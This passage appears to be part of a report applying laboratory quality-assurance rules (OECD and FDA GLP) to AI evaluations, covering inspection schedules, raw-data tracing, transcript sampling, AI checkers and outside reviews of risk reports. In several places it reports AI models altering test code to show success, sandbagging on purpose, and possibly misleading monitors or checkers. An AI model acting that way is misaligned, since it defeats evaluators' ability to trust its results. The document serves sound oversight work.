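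In 2022 the OECD accepted much of what the FDA had rejected. It allows process-based inspections of steps that staff repeat very often, and recognises that some studies may then receive no individual inspection during the experimental work. It notes that some monitoring authorities do not allow this and require an inspection of part of the experimental work in every study. The FDA's 1987 position is equally strict.

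The UK GLP Monitoring Authority is more relaxed. Its 2015 guidance recommends process-based inspections for laboratories with many short studies, because these inspections greatly reduce the number of individual inspections needed. Its *Guidance on content of QA Statement* (2022) requires a programme in which all necessary critical phases are inspected "at an appropriate frequency", and lets the laboratory decide what is appropriate.

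### Choosing the critical phases

One commenter on the FDA's 1984 proposal asked the agency to identify the critical phases of a study. The FDA declined even to define the term, so laboratories have to choose the phases themselves. Under OECD guidance the QA unit chooses, but it should consult the study director or another expert who understands the method. This gives directors some influence over what the inspectors see, but without their help an inspector might spend time on a step that isn't critical.

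A simple task can be a critical phase. OECD guidance advises inspecting a new or rare task in each study, even a simple one, until staff have shown they can do it reliably. A complicated task that has gone well for years may need only occasional inspection. The guidance also advises inspectors to consider whether the test substance is unusual.

An AI evaluation has at least six phases in which a mistake could ruin the result. Most of the problems in the table also appear in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

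| Critical phase | What could go wrong | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the model | Staff load the wrong checkpoint, or a software fault makes the right one perform worse | The digital fingerprint of the files, and scores on a few familiar questions |
| Preparing the test environment | The model can reach the internet or find a file containing the solution | Whether somebody tested the connection and searched the files |
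| Elicitation | Testers give up too early, or adjust their prompts on the same questions they later report | The record of prompts and settings, and which questions the testers practised on |
| Grading | The software misreads answers, or an AI grader is too lenient | A sample of answers that people have also graded |
| Excluding and repeating runs | Staff discard a run because they dislike the result | Whether every run in the computer logs has a label and every exclusion has a reason |
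| Searching for cheating | The model deletes a test it is failing, and nobody notices | Some of the transcripts that the search software cleared |

An inspector doesn't need to be an AI expert to catch a serious mistake in elicitation. The International Network recommends dividing the test questions into three sets. Testers use a handful to explore how the model behaves, typically 70 to 80% to improve the prompts and settings, and the rest only for the reported score. The guidance describes reusing the practice questions for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. An inspector could detect this by comparing two lists of question numbers, but deciding whether the testers had found the best possible prompts would take a specialist.

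### Setting the schedule

The OECD advises laboratories to schedule inspections by risk, which it defines as a combination of three things:

- probability: how likely is the problem?
- detectability: would anybody notice it?
- impact: how much harm would it do to the data and to compliance with GLP?

The 2015 British guidance defined risk only by probability and impact. Adding detectability is useful because a frequent error that a computer catches immediately may need less attention than a rare one that nobody would notice.

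The OECD illustrates this with specimen tubes that staff identify by hand before analysis. If a second person checks the labels, the laboratory is more likely to catch a mistake. If a validated bar-code reader identifies the tubes instead, mistakes become rarer and the QA unit can spend less time on that step, though even low-risk work needs some inspection.

Loading an AI model is similar. Testing the wrong checkpoint would make the result worthless. If an engineer picks the checkpoint from a list of nearly identical names, a mistake is fairly likely and hard to spot, so an inspector should check this step in every important evaluation. If software compares the checkpoint's fingerprint with the one in the evaluation plan and blocks the evaluation when they differ, inspecting the software quarterly may be enough.

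Excluding runs is riskier because runs often fail for innocent reasons, so an exclusion attracts little attention. A report that omits an unwelcome run looks just like an honest one, and no software can reliably decide whether the stated reason for an exclusion was the real one. The QA unit should therefore check each exclusion in any evaluation that could affect a release.

A laboratory estimates the risks from its past deviations, the errors its routine quality control has caught and the findings of earlier inspections. Management approves the assessment and reviews it periodically to account for changes such as a heavier workload, new technology or the departure of key staff. An AI developer that changes its testing software every few weeks would have to review its assessment much more often than a toxicology laboratory.

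The method has two weaknesses. OECD guidance allows a laboratory to rate an activity as low risk if several rounds of inspection have found no problems. But inspectors are unlikely to find problems in an activity they rarely inspect, so it can come to look safe. Occasional random inspections would help correct this. Managers may also rate a test as low risk to avoid having it examined. They have to document their reasons, which at least gives an outside inspector something to challenge.

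### A year with 480 evaluations

Suppose an AI developer releases 12 models a year and runs 40 evaluations on each, making 480 studies. The QA unit individually inspects 60 studies that are new or could determine whether a model is released. Every quarter, it inspects ten routine processes, such as loading checkpoints and grading multiple-choice answers. It also visits eight facility areas once a year, including log storage, access controls and isolated test networks.

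| Type of inspection | Calculation | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| Study-based | 60 evaluations × 1 | 60 |
| Process-based | 10 processes × 4 | 40 |
| Facility-based | 8 areas × 1 | 8 |
| Total | | 108 |

Nobody would individually inspect the other 420 evaluations while they were in progress. The OECD's guidance allows this, but the FDA's rule would require the unit to inspect all 480. The developer might try to avoid that requirement by putting all 40 tests of a model under one umbrella protocol and calling them a single study. One inspection per release might then satisfy the FDA's wording, but an inspector who had watched the biology test would know nothing about the network test.

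The total of 108 is also a minimum, because it counts only one visit to each of the 60 evaluations. The QA statement for the invented network test lists inspections on six dates, and six inspections for each evaluation would make the total 408. The OECD also requires QA staff to inspect every final report. For routine short studies, they can check a general report from time to time and inspect only the short supplement for each study, which would save the developer a good deal of staff time.

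Quarterly inspections may be too infrequent for a company that releases a model every month. If a fault entered the grading software the day after an inspection, it could affect three releases, and as many as 120 evaluations, before the next inspection. A toxicology laboratory might still be able to correct a study in progress, but the AI developer would already have released the models. It would be safer to inspect a process whenever its software changes, as well as every quarter.

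A new model can also disrupt an unchanged test. For example, if the grading software reads the answer from the last line and the new model ends its responses with a friendly remark, the software will mark correct answers as wrong and the model will appear less capable than it is. A new chemical can also cause surprises in a laboratory study, but it is unlikely to interfere with the balance used to weigh the rats.

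Under OECD guidance, an unusual test item is a reason to inspect a study individually. If every new model counted as unusual, no AI evaluation would be routine, and process-based inspections would be useless. It would be more practical for staff to try a few questions on each new model and read the transcripts before running the full test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already recommends small trial runs. For a routine evaluation, the inspector could then check that somebody had done the trial and dealt with any problems.

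### Watching an automated test

The OECD calls it "essential" for inspectors to be physically present where the work takes place. It accepts video calls and similar methods only in exceptional situations, such as for health and safety reasons, and the laboratory must make sure they provide a similar level of oversight. This makes sense in an animal laboratory, because a technician who writes down the weights from memory at the end of the day may still produce a tidy record, and only somebody in the room would know how it was made.

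Watching a computer run an AI test would reveal almost nothing, but the computer can log every command and answer, and an inspector can study the log later much more carefully than anyone could follow the test live. The British guidance warns that it is hard to ensure that what inspectors observe is representative of daily work, and people tend to be more careful when somebody is watching. Picking a past run at random also lets the inspector see work that nobody prepared for the inspection.

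This works only if the log is complete and nobody has altered it. OECD guidance tells QA staff to check who can modify electronic raw data and whether the system keeps a proper history of changes. At an AI developer, an inspector could sit with an engineer who starts a short test job, changes a setting and stops the job early. If the log doesn't show all three actions, the inspector knows not to rely on it. This test would be worth repeating after every major change to the system.

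People still make many of the important decisions in an automated evaluation. They choose the prompts, decide that a run was faulty, settle disagreements between graders and, in an uplift trial, supervise the volunteers. A log might show that somebody stopped a run because of a "software fault", but not that the team had just been discussing how badly the run was going. An inspector should therefore attend some of these discussions. If the team meets by video, joining the call is enough.

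An inspector who reads the logs only after the test has finished is often too late, because the developer may have no time or computers left to repeat the test. Following the FDA's advice on timing, an inspector should check the model, the settings and the test environment before the first run, then read the first transcript before the team continues. In the invented network test, the inspector visited on 5 October. Staying to read the first run's transcript might have revealed the router fault a week before the team found it.

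Software could also compare the checkpoint, settings and number of runs with the evaluation plan in all 480 evaluations, and report any differences. In GLP terms, this would be quality control, and the QA unit would have to inspect the software itself. This check alone probably wouldn't satisfy the FDA, which expects somebody to inspect each study. But an inspector who started with the software's list of differences could examine each of the 420 routine evaluations briefly, preferably after its first few questions, while there was still time to fix a mistake.

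## Tracing a reported result back to the raw data

After the last run of a test, the QA unit stops watching the work and starts comparing the report with the raw data. Section 58.3(k) of the Code of Federal Regulations defines raw data as the original records needed to reconstruct and evaluate the report. These can include handwritten notes, photographs, dictated tapes and readings from automatic instruments, and an exact copy can replace the original.

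A practical test of reconstruction is whether a stranger could rebuild the report using only the archive. Suppose the sweetener report states that female rats on the highest dose gained 12% less weight than untreated females. To check that figure, the stranger would need every weight, a list of which rat received which dose, the reason for leaving out any rat, and the calculation. They wouldn't have to repeat the study or agree with the study director about what the 12% means. If they get 9%, or can't find the weights for two cages, the report has a problem. Section 58.185 helps by requiring the report to describe the calculations and state where the laboratory keeps the records.

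The OECD's *Application of GLP Principles to Computerised Systems* (2016) distinguishes raw data from derived data, such as an average weight, which anyone can recalculate from the raw data. In an answer about databases posted in August 2026, the OECD says a laboratory must be able to show that it can fully reconstruct the processing between the two.

### Raw data in an AI evaluation

The transcript of each run is raw data. A score is derived data if software compares the model's answer with an answer key, because anyone can repeat the comparison. If another AI model does the grading, its original verdict is also raw data, because repeating the grading may give a different score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from its word choice. *Log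 analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) recommends keeping the verdict with the grader's input and marking instructions.

For the same reason, a developer can't delete a transcript and expect to regenerate it later, even with the random seed, the number that lets software repeat the same "random" choices. The seed is still worth keeping because it shows how the software picked the questions or assigned volunteers to groups.

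The archive also needs the checkpoint's fingerprint, the settings and the exact version of the test code. It should include failed and excluded runs, with a label on every run showing whether it was for practice, debugging or the reported result. It should also hold the model's complete input because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, an agent's instructions can come from the test, from the software around the model and from the company that serves the model.

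Some records that seem worthless turn out to be needed later. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a problem with AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that error messages had shown the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", a clue that it was being tested. A team that had deleted its error messages to save space could not have found this problem.

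Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, stores its logs in a searchable format from the start. Dubois and colleagues used it to run Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, ten times, and could then search the model's messages, compare scores and filter out incomplete runs. They filtered a working copy drawn from a larger archive, which is good practice because a QA inspector would also want to see the incomplete runs.

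Somebody has to enter the reason a researcher abandoned a run, because software can't record it automatically. The rest of the log's contents may depend on the team's settings, so before the first real run an inspector should check a trial log for each item the archive needs.

### Audit trails, access and retention

An audit trail records who changed what, and when. Suppose the grading software marks run 812 as a fail because the model typed a full stop after the secret code, and a researcher changes the grade to a pass. Under section 58.130(e), the system must keep the original grade visible and record the reason, the date and the person responsible.

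The OECD's *Quality Assurance and GLP* (2022) tells QA staff to pay particular attention to changes made long after the original entry. In a test of dangerous capabilities, one correction an hour after the run is unremarkable, but 40 changes from pass to fail on the evening before a release would need a strong justification.

OECD guidance on computer systems bars study staff from changing the audit trail's settings. It also advises against giving administrator rights to anyone with a potential interest in the data. At an AI developer, the evaluation lead could read and annotate the logs, but someone outside the team should control their deletion.

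The OECD's *GLP Data Integrity* (2021) asks people to understand how data moves through the systems they are responsible for, so they can put controls where they matter most. In an AI evaluation, data might pass from the model's server to a transcript, a grader, a spreadsheet and finally the system card. The spreadsheet is a likely weak point, especially if people copy figures into it by hand. The OECD's guidance on computer systems rules out the uncontrolled use of spreadsheets for entering data.

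The American retention periods are surprisingly short. A laboratory must keep its records for at least the shortest of these periods:

- two years after the FDA approves the product
- five years after the company submits the study
- two years after the study ends, if the company never submits it.

If a company submits the sweetener study in January 2027 and the FDA approves the sweetener a year later, the laboratory may discard the records in January 2030, unless another rule requires it to keep them longer. People may still be eating the sweetener then. The OECD does not expect countries to agree on a common period, because national laws and product types differ.

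An AI developer should keep its records for at least as long as anyone uses the model, because questions can arise months later. Anthropic found an incident from January 2026 when it searched old transcripts again in August. The text takes up little storage space. Dubois and colleagues allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and at roughly four characters a token, 2,000 transcripts of that length would take up about 20 gigabytes.

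The developer should also keep a copy of the checkpoint, although it is much larger and more attractive to thieves. Like the reserve sample of sweetener, the copy would let someone test the same product again. OECD guidance also requires a laboratory to keep the source code of its computer systems for at least as long as the study records.

### From a pass rate back to the model

Suppose a system card states that checkpoint 0914 succeeded in 31% of its attempts at a set of security puzzles. The team ran each of the 200 puzzles ten times. An inspector could trace the figure back as follows.

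| What the inspector confirms | Record needed | Plausible error |
|---|---|---|
| The card gives the right figure | The final table of results | Somebody copied the figure from another model's row |
| 620 passes in 2,000 runs make 31% | Every score, and the code for the calculation | The code ignores 150 failed runs that ran out of time, which raises the rate to 33.5% |
| These are the right 2,000 runs | The computer log of every run, with labels and reasons for exclusions | The team counted 30 practice runs that used weaker prompts |
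| Run 1,204 was a pass | The grader's input, prompt and verdict | The grader accepted a sample code from the instructions |
| The model solved the puzzle itself | The full transcript, including what its tools returned | The model found the answer on a website |
| The model worked under the planned conditions | Its instructions, tools, token budget and random seed | An old settings file halved the budget |
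| The test stayed the same | The code version for each run | An engineer changed the grader after run 900 |
| The model was checkpoint 0914 | The fingerprint that the server recorded when it loaded the model | The server loaded checkpoint 0912 |

The first three checks are mostly arithmetic and comparing lists, so software can do them for all 2,000 runs. Checking a pass usually means reading the transcript, and an inspector who only compared the card with the table of scores would miss some serious errors.

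Kirgis and colleagues collected real examples in which some agents found the answers to hacking puzzles in online blogs and others altered the test code so that it reported success. Errors also make models look weaker than they are. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from METR, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. When Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test, they found that mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had made leading agents look less reliable, understating by nearly 50% how often they succeeded on all five attempts at a task.

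Underestimates are especially worrying in tests of dangerous abilities. In the Cybench example, the model scored unexpectedly badly. Dubois and colleagues read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that in several the agent had given up halfway or had declined to take important steps, often calling them "too dangerous". A table of scores doesn't distinguish refusal from inability, but a user who got past the refusal might be able to get the model to do the task.

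Some grades can be disputed even when the records are complete, and settling them takes a second expert opinion. The inspector's job is to make sure that the second expert would have everything needed to judge the grade.

The OECD advises QA staff to inspect the final report once all the raw data is in, routine quality control is complete and nobody intends further major changes. The QA unit must be told about any later change. In another of its August 2026 answers, the OECD says an amendment to a report should include the original passage, the new one and a signed QA statement. OpenAI's correction of GPT-6 Astra's health scores would not meet that standard because it omitted the old figures.

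### How many transcripts to read

Nobody is likely to read 2,000 long transcripts to check one figure in a system card. The OECD allows QA staff to check a sample when a study has a lot of raw data. The laboratory must set rules for choosing the sample, at random or otherwise, and decide in advance what to do if the inspector finds an error.

Suppose k of the N transcripts are bad and the inspector reads n of them, chosen at random. C(N, n) is the number of different samples the inspector could draw, and C(N − k, n) is the number that contain no bad transcripts. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

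1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

For 2,000 transcripts, the formula gives these results.

| Bad transcripts among 2,000 | Chance of finding at least one in 100 | Chance of finding at least one in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 5 | 23% | 56% |
| 20 | 64% | 96% |
| 100 | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

An inspector who reads 300 transcripts and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 20 of the 2,000 are bad. That is reassuring for the 31% pass rate, because 20 wrong grades would change it by at most one percentage point. It is much less reassuring if the company wants to report that the model never tried to sabotage its task. A single attempt would disprove that claim, and the inspector would have an 85% chance of missing the attempt. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise people searching for rare, dangerous actions to focus on not missing any, since they can check a few false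 alarms by hand.

The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every bad transcript they read. If the inspector notices only 70% of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 bad transcripts in a sample of 100 falls from 64% to about 51%.

### When somebody removes records

Random sampling works well for finding honest mistakes, even if they all happened on the same night, because every transcript in the archive is equally likely to be sampled. But it can't detect that somebody has removed transcripts. If a manager deletes 20 embarrassing transcripts from an archive of 2,000 before the inspection, the inspector could read all 1,980 that remain and find nothing wrong. IBT's replacement mice are a similar case, because a manager had ordered that they be kept out of the records.

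To detect missing records, an inspector needs a count from a source that the study team does not control. Section 58.107 requires laboratory staff to document each delivery and distribution of the test substance. If the laboratory has used far more sweetener than the listed rats could have eaten, the inspector should ask whether there were other rats. An AI developer's computer job logs and usage bills can provide a similar count. If they show 2,140 runs of the checkpoint on the puzzles and the archive contains 2,120, someone has to account for the other 20 runs.

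The inspector should draw the sample only after the archivist has locked the files, because a team that knows which 100 transcripts the inspector will read can tidy those and leave the rest. Section 58.190 allows laboratories to use commercial archives, and an AI developer could deposit an encrypted copy of its logs with an outside company as the runs finish. A manager who later wanted to remove a transcript would then need that company's help.

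None of this would stop a team from running a secret test on computers that the inspector doesn't know about.

### AI models as checkers

AI models can read every transcript, so they are an obvious alternative to sampling. Dubois and colleagues found simple keyword searches inadequate for detecting refusals, because models phrase refusals in many ways. They describe AI checkers as promising for some signals, such as open signs of cheating, and less so for subtle ones. They say the checkers' performance varies with the context and is best with human oversight.

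In an example from Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly" because a high score on physics questions would bring a penalty. A checker should catch that fairly easily. But if a model underperforms on purpose without writing down why, the transcript may look like a record of an ordinary failure.

Even an imperfect checker can save a lot of work. Suppose it catches 18 of 20 bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the 1,980 good ones. Staff would read 117 flagged transcripts and find 18 bad ones, while a random sample of 117 would contain about one. These error rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones for its own checker and test.

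The International Network recommends checking automatic graders against a sample of human judgments. That may not be enough here, because when bad transcripts are rare, the sample may contain too few of them to show how many the checker misses. The QA unit could also plant copies of 50 transcripts with known problems among the others and count how many the checker finds. It would need to include subtle problems as well as obvious ones, and keep the planted copies out of the reported score.

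Other precautions take little effort. The checker can start afresh with each transcript and judge it before seeing the grader's verdict. A model from another company may be less likely to share the tested model's blind spots, although the developer might not want to send it confidential transcripts. The tested model wrote much of the text that the checker reads, and could have included instructions meant to mislead the checker.

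Under OECD guidance, a laboratory must validate a computer system before relying on it and assess whether a change requires retesting. An AI developer should do the same for its checker, repeating the test with planted transcripts whenever it switches to a new model. The archive should also keep the checker's version, its prompt and its verdict on each transcript, so that a later inspector can see which transcripts no person read.

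## Second opinions on judgments: pathology peer review

At the end of the sweetener study, technicians mount thin slices of each rat's organs on glass slides. A pathologist examines them under a microscope and judges whether the tissue is normal and, if not, what is wrong and how severe it is. A QA inspector can check that each slide came from the right rat and that the tables in the report match the pathologist's signed findings. But if the pathologist mistakes an early tumour for a harmless swelling, the report will be wrong even though all the records agree.

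The OECD's *Guidance on the GLP Requirements for Peer Review of Histopathology* (Document 16, 2014) describes slide reading as a matter of expert opinion. Many laboratories therefore ask a second pathologist to reread some of the slides, a practice called pathology peer review. GLP doesn't strictly require it, but most authorities that receive the studies expect some. The American rules don't mention it. The FDA's *Pathology Peer Review in Nonclinical Toxicology Studies* (2021), a set of questions and answers, gives advice that laboratories may depart from if they still comply with the law.

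A disputed diagnosis can change a study's main result, which is often the highest dose that caused no harm. Suppose the pathologist finds slightly swollen liver cells in several rats on the middle dose. The highest harmless dose is the low one if the swelling counts as harm, but it may be the middle one if it doesn't.

### How the review works

The study plan, or an amendment to it, should explain how the laboratory will choose slides for review. In the sweetener study, the laboratory might send the reviewer the livers of all 80 rats and a sample of the other organs. The OECD wants enough detail for someone to reconstruct the choice later, but enough flexibility to add slides if the pathologist finds something unexpected.

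The FDA recommends a reviewer with suitable training, and says it can help if the reviewer knows the strain of animal or what the product did in other species. OECD guidance treats the reviewer as a contributing scientist rather than a principal investigator, because the reviewer interprets data and doesn't generate it. The study director remains responsible for ensuring that the review follows GLP.

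The reviewer rereads the slides, and the two pathologists discuss any differences. The study pathologist may change or keep a diagnosis, and remains solely responsible for the pathology report. The FDA advises the reviewer not to sign that report.

If the two pathologists can't agree, they follow a procedure that the laboratory wrote in advance. The laboratory may send the slides to a panel of experienced pathologists, known as a pathology working group. It then attaches the panel's conclusions to the final report as a separate document.

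The reviewer also signs and dates a statement for the final report. According to the FDA's list, the statement gives the dates of the review; the tissues, animals and dose groups reviewed; why they were chosen; and the documents the reviewer used. It also says whether the two pathologists agreed on the diagnoses and whether the reviewer worked under GLP. The last point matters because the leading expert on a disease may work somewhere without a GLP system.

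When the pathologists have no significant differences, the OECD accepts a simple statement that the review took place and that the report presents the agreed findings. A reader can't tell from such a statement whether the pathologists agreed from the start.

### What happens to the first opinion

A retrospective review takes place after the study pathologist has signed the pathology report. Any changed diagnosis goes into an amendment, so a reader can compare the old finding with the new one. A contemporaneous review takes place before the signature. The FDA advises the study pathologist to write up the findings before this review begins, but the pathology report need not mention later changes to them. This is because the FDA regards the review as part of an "iterative" process of reaching a diagnosis.

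This policy goes back to a request from a commenter on the 1984 proposal to revise the GLP rules. The commenter asked the FDA to make clear that, for slide readings, only the pathologist's signed report counted as raw data. The FDA replied in 1987 that it agreed but saw no need to change its definition. It explained that pathologists often revise their notes as they refine a diagnosis, and that nobody needs those notes to reconstruct the study because the laboratory keeps the slides and a second pathologist can read them again.

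That helps establish whether the final diagnosis is right, but it is less useful for establishing how the pathologist arrived at it. Suppose the pathologist first calls borderline liver cells damaged, then changes the diagnosis to normal. A later expert could find either diagnosis reasonable and would never know about the change. By contrast, a technician who corrects a rat's weight has to leave the original figure legible.

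Later guidance closes part of the gap. Since 2017 the OECD has expected laboratories to keep all letters and emails about differences between the two pathologists that could affect a study's conclusions, even in a contemporaneous review. The FDA also wants laboratories to keep records of such exchanges, including meeting minutes. But its guidance doesn't cover "casual discussions", and two pathologists sharing a microscope could settle a difference without writing anything down.

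The FDA considered a stricter rule. According to RAPS, its draft guidance asked the reviewer to document a difference of interpretation before discussing it with the study pathologist. The final version drops this and instead suggests, as one option, that the laboratory lock the first diagnoses in an electronic system before the review begins.

Neither the FDA nor the OECD says how often peer review changes a diagnosis. The OECD says only that it can do so, and that the change can alter a study's conclusions. An estimate based on final reports would miss many of the changes that pathologists made before signing.

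### Pressure from the sponsor

OECD guidance lets the sponsor require a particular reviewer. The company that makes the sweetener could therefore choose its own pathologist, who might persuade the study pathologist that the swollen cells are harmless. The study pathologist works for a laboratory that probably wants the company's next study. If the study pathologist does change their opinion, the original one may never appear in the report.

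Letting the sponsor choose the reviewing pathologist is defensible. A pathologist who has read the slides from every study of the sweetener can use the same terms throughout and may recognise an effect that a newcomer would miss. First readings are also often provisional. Someone who has seen all 80 livers may reasonably regrade the first ten, but might hesitate if every change looked like an admission of error. The study pathologist can also refuse to make any changes.

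These arguments justify having a knowledgeable reviewer and allowing second thoughts, but not discarding the first opinion, especially when the laboratory could easily lock it in a database. The FDA asks the managers of both the laboratory and the sponsor to protect the two pathologists' independence, but lets the managers choose how.

OECD Document 21 (2020) is a position paper on sponsors' influence on the conclusions of GLP studies. The OECD refers laboratories to it when they ask whether they may reopen a study after the final report. This matters for peer review because a sponsor that dislikes a diagnosis can also ask for a retrospective review, although that review at least results in an amendment.

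### Judgments in AI evaluations

AI evaluations also involve judgments that a QA inspector can't check against a record.

| Judgment | What an inspector can confirm | What takes a second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Does a transcript show deception? | The transcript is complete and the grader's verdict is on file | Whether the model misled its user or made an honest mistake |
| Does a partial success count? | The report says correctly how far the model got | Whether a model that stole a password but never reached the secret file has shown a dangerous ability |
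| Has the model crossed a threshold? | The scores are correct, and managers set the threshold before the test | Whether a mixture of high and low scores amounts to the ability that the threshold describes |

Deception can be especially hard to judge. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, notes that the model often seemed to explain away incomplete solutions, for example by calling them "directionally correct". Readers might disagree about whether this is an attempt to mislead or an optimistic description of poor work. METR first raised it as a possible sign that the model would hide things from a monitor, then withdrew the objection after Anthropic revised its report.

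A developer can measure how much its graders agree, for example by having two people independently read the same 100 transcripts and mark each one as deceptive or honest.

| | Second grader: deceptive | Second grader: honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: deceptive | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First grader: honest | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 transcripts, which sounds impressive. But most of the transcripts are honest, so the two would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. If the graders had given the same number of each verdict at random, both would have said "deceptive" with a probability of 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006, and both would have said "honest" with a probability of 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.846. The expected agreement is therefore 0.852, and kappa is:

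(0.92 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) = 0.46

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A grader who marked all 100 transcripts as honest without opening them would match the first grader on 90, but kappa would be 0.

When deception is rare, a few verdicts can change kappa a lot. If the second grader had flagged two more of the first grader's ten, kappa would have risen to 0.63. The developer should therefore publish the whole table, and perhaps give the graders extra transcripts that look suspicious. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the graders are right, because two people who learned the same mistaken rule will agree.

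The eight disputed transcripts matter more than the statistic because the developer could report a deception rate of 4% by counting only the transcripts that both graders flagged, or 12% by counting every transcript that either flagged. The evaluation plan should specify which count to use before anyone reads a transcript. In the invented network test, two people already read every successful run. The plan could also require each of them to lock a verdict before seeing the other's, and name a third expert to settle disagreements. The developer should calculate kappa from the locked verdicts, since the graders may agree on everything once they have talked.

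### Outside reviews of AI tests and risk reports

Outside experts have already reviewed several AI companies' safety work, though they have mostly examined methods and arguments and have not regraded whole sets of transcripts. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

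METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's conclusion. METR had seen an unredacted draft, the internal review and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It thought Anthropic was too confident that Claude Opus 4 couldn't conceal bad intentions, because a model might learn to act on them without writing down any reasoning. Discussion between METR and Anthropic improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

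METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to make its reasoning look innocent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. METR had less success checking facts itself. It had permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published, and it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models. A QA unit with access to the training records could have checked both the training pressure and the computing estimates more easily.

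Preparing for a reviewer can also expose mistakes. Anthropic says it discovered the fourth of its unauthorised-access incidents because staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the first search had missed.

OpenAI brought in reviewers earlier, when they could still change the tests. In 2025 it was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and retrain. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI retrained the model to be more dangerous in biology and hacking. OpenAI says it asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it because the retraining took so many resources.

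METR (2025) was one of the reviewers. It saw a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a different model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting 9.

One of them concerned ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on the three other biology tests, so this one could determine how dangerous a model appeared. METR asked for further checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.

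METR was less satisfied about thresholds. It asked which results would lead OpenAI to rate a model's biological abilities as "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but didn't disclose them. METR's account originally referred to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove the reference. METR disclosed the removal, but readers can't see the earlier wording, just as they can't see a diagnosis that a pathologist changed before signing.

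METR's 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report left a much better record, and a fuller one than the FDA asks pathologists to keep. METR published one review of the version it received on 11 February and another of the version from 3 March, along with a list of the two significant and six minor objections it had dropped in between.

The same review describes opinions that changed under questioning. Anthropic's report said that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The model's system card shows that three had originally thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, which readers of the report alone would not have known. The employees may have had good reasons, but METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

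In May 2026 METR reviewed another Anthropic report and found that the summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". A QA inspector could have caught this by comparing the summary with the responses. METR also objected that a small survey with few answer options revealed little about the risk of AI automating research, a criticism that takes expertise. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because its own tests supported it.

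Anthropic has had considerable power over some of these reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied entirely on the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In a GLP study that follows the FDA's advice, the reviewer's signed statement goes into the final report even if the sponsor objects.

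In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is independent enough. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with similar ties would probably have to withdraw. The objection is fair, and is much like the objection to a pathologist chosen by the sponsor. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic count in its favour, but readers can't know whether it softened others.

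Anthropic has also asked an AI model for a second opinion. Its August 2026 Risk Report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, and The Next Web reports that the company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code for this review. A model can read far more of this material than a person can, and might find contradictions that people don't have time to look for. But Mythos 5 was one of the models assessed, and if it were misaligned, it might have a reason to approve the report.

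The hardest disagreement so far is about whether a threshold was crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't easily decide who is right. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

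A GLP laboratory could send such a dispute to a working group. An AI developer and its reviewer could do the same if they agreed on the members before testing began. Each side might choose one expert, and those two could choose a third. The group would read the unredacted evidence and publish its conclusion, including any dissent. It would have no say over the release, just as a panel of pathologists doesn't decide whether a sweetener goes on sale.

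## Outside inspectors, regulators and penalties

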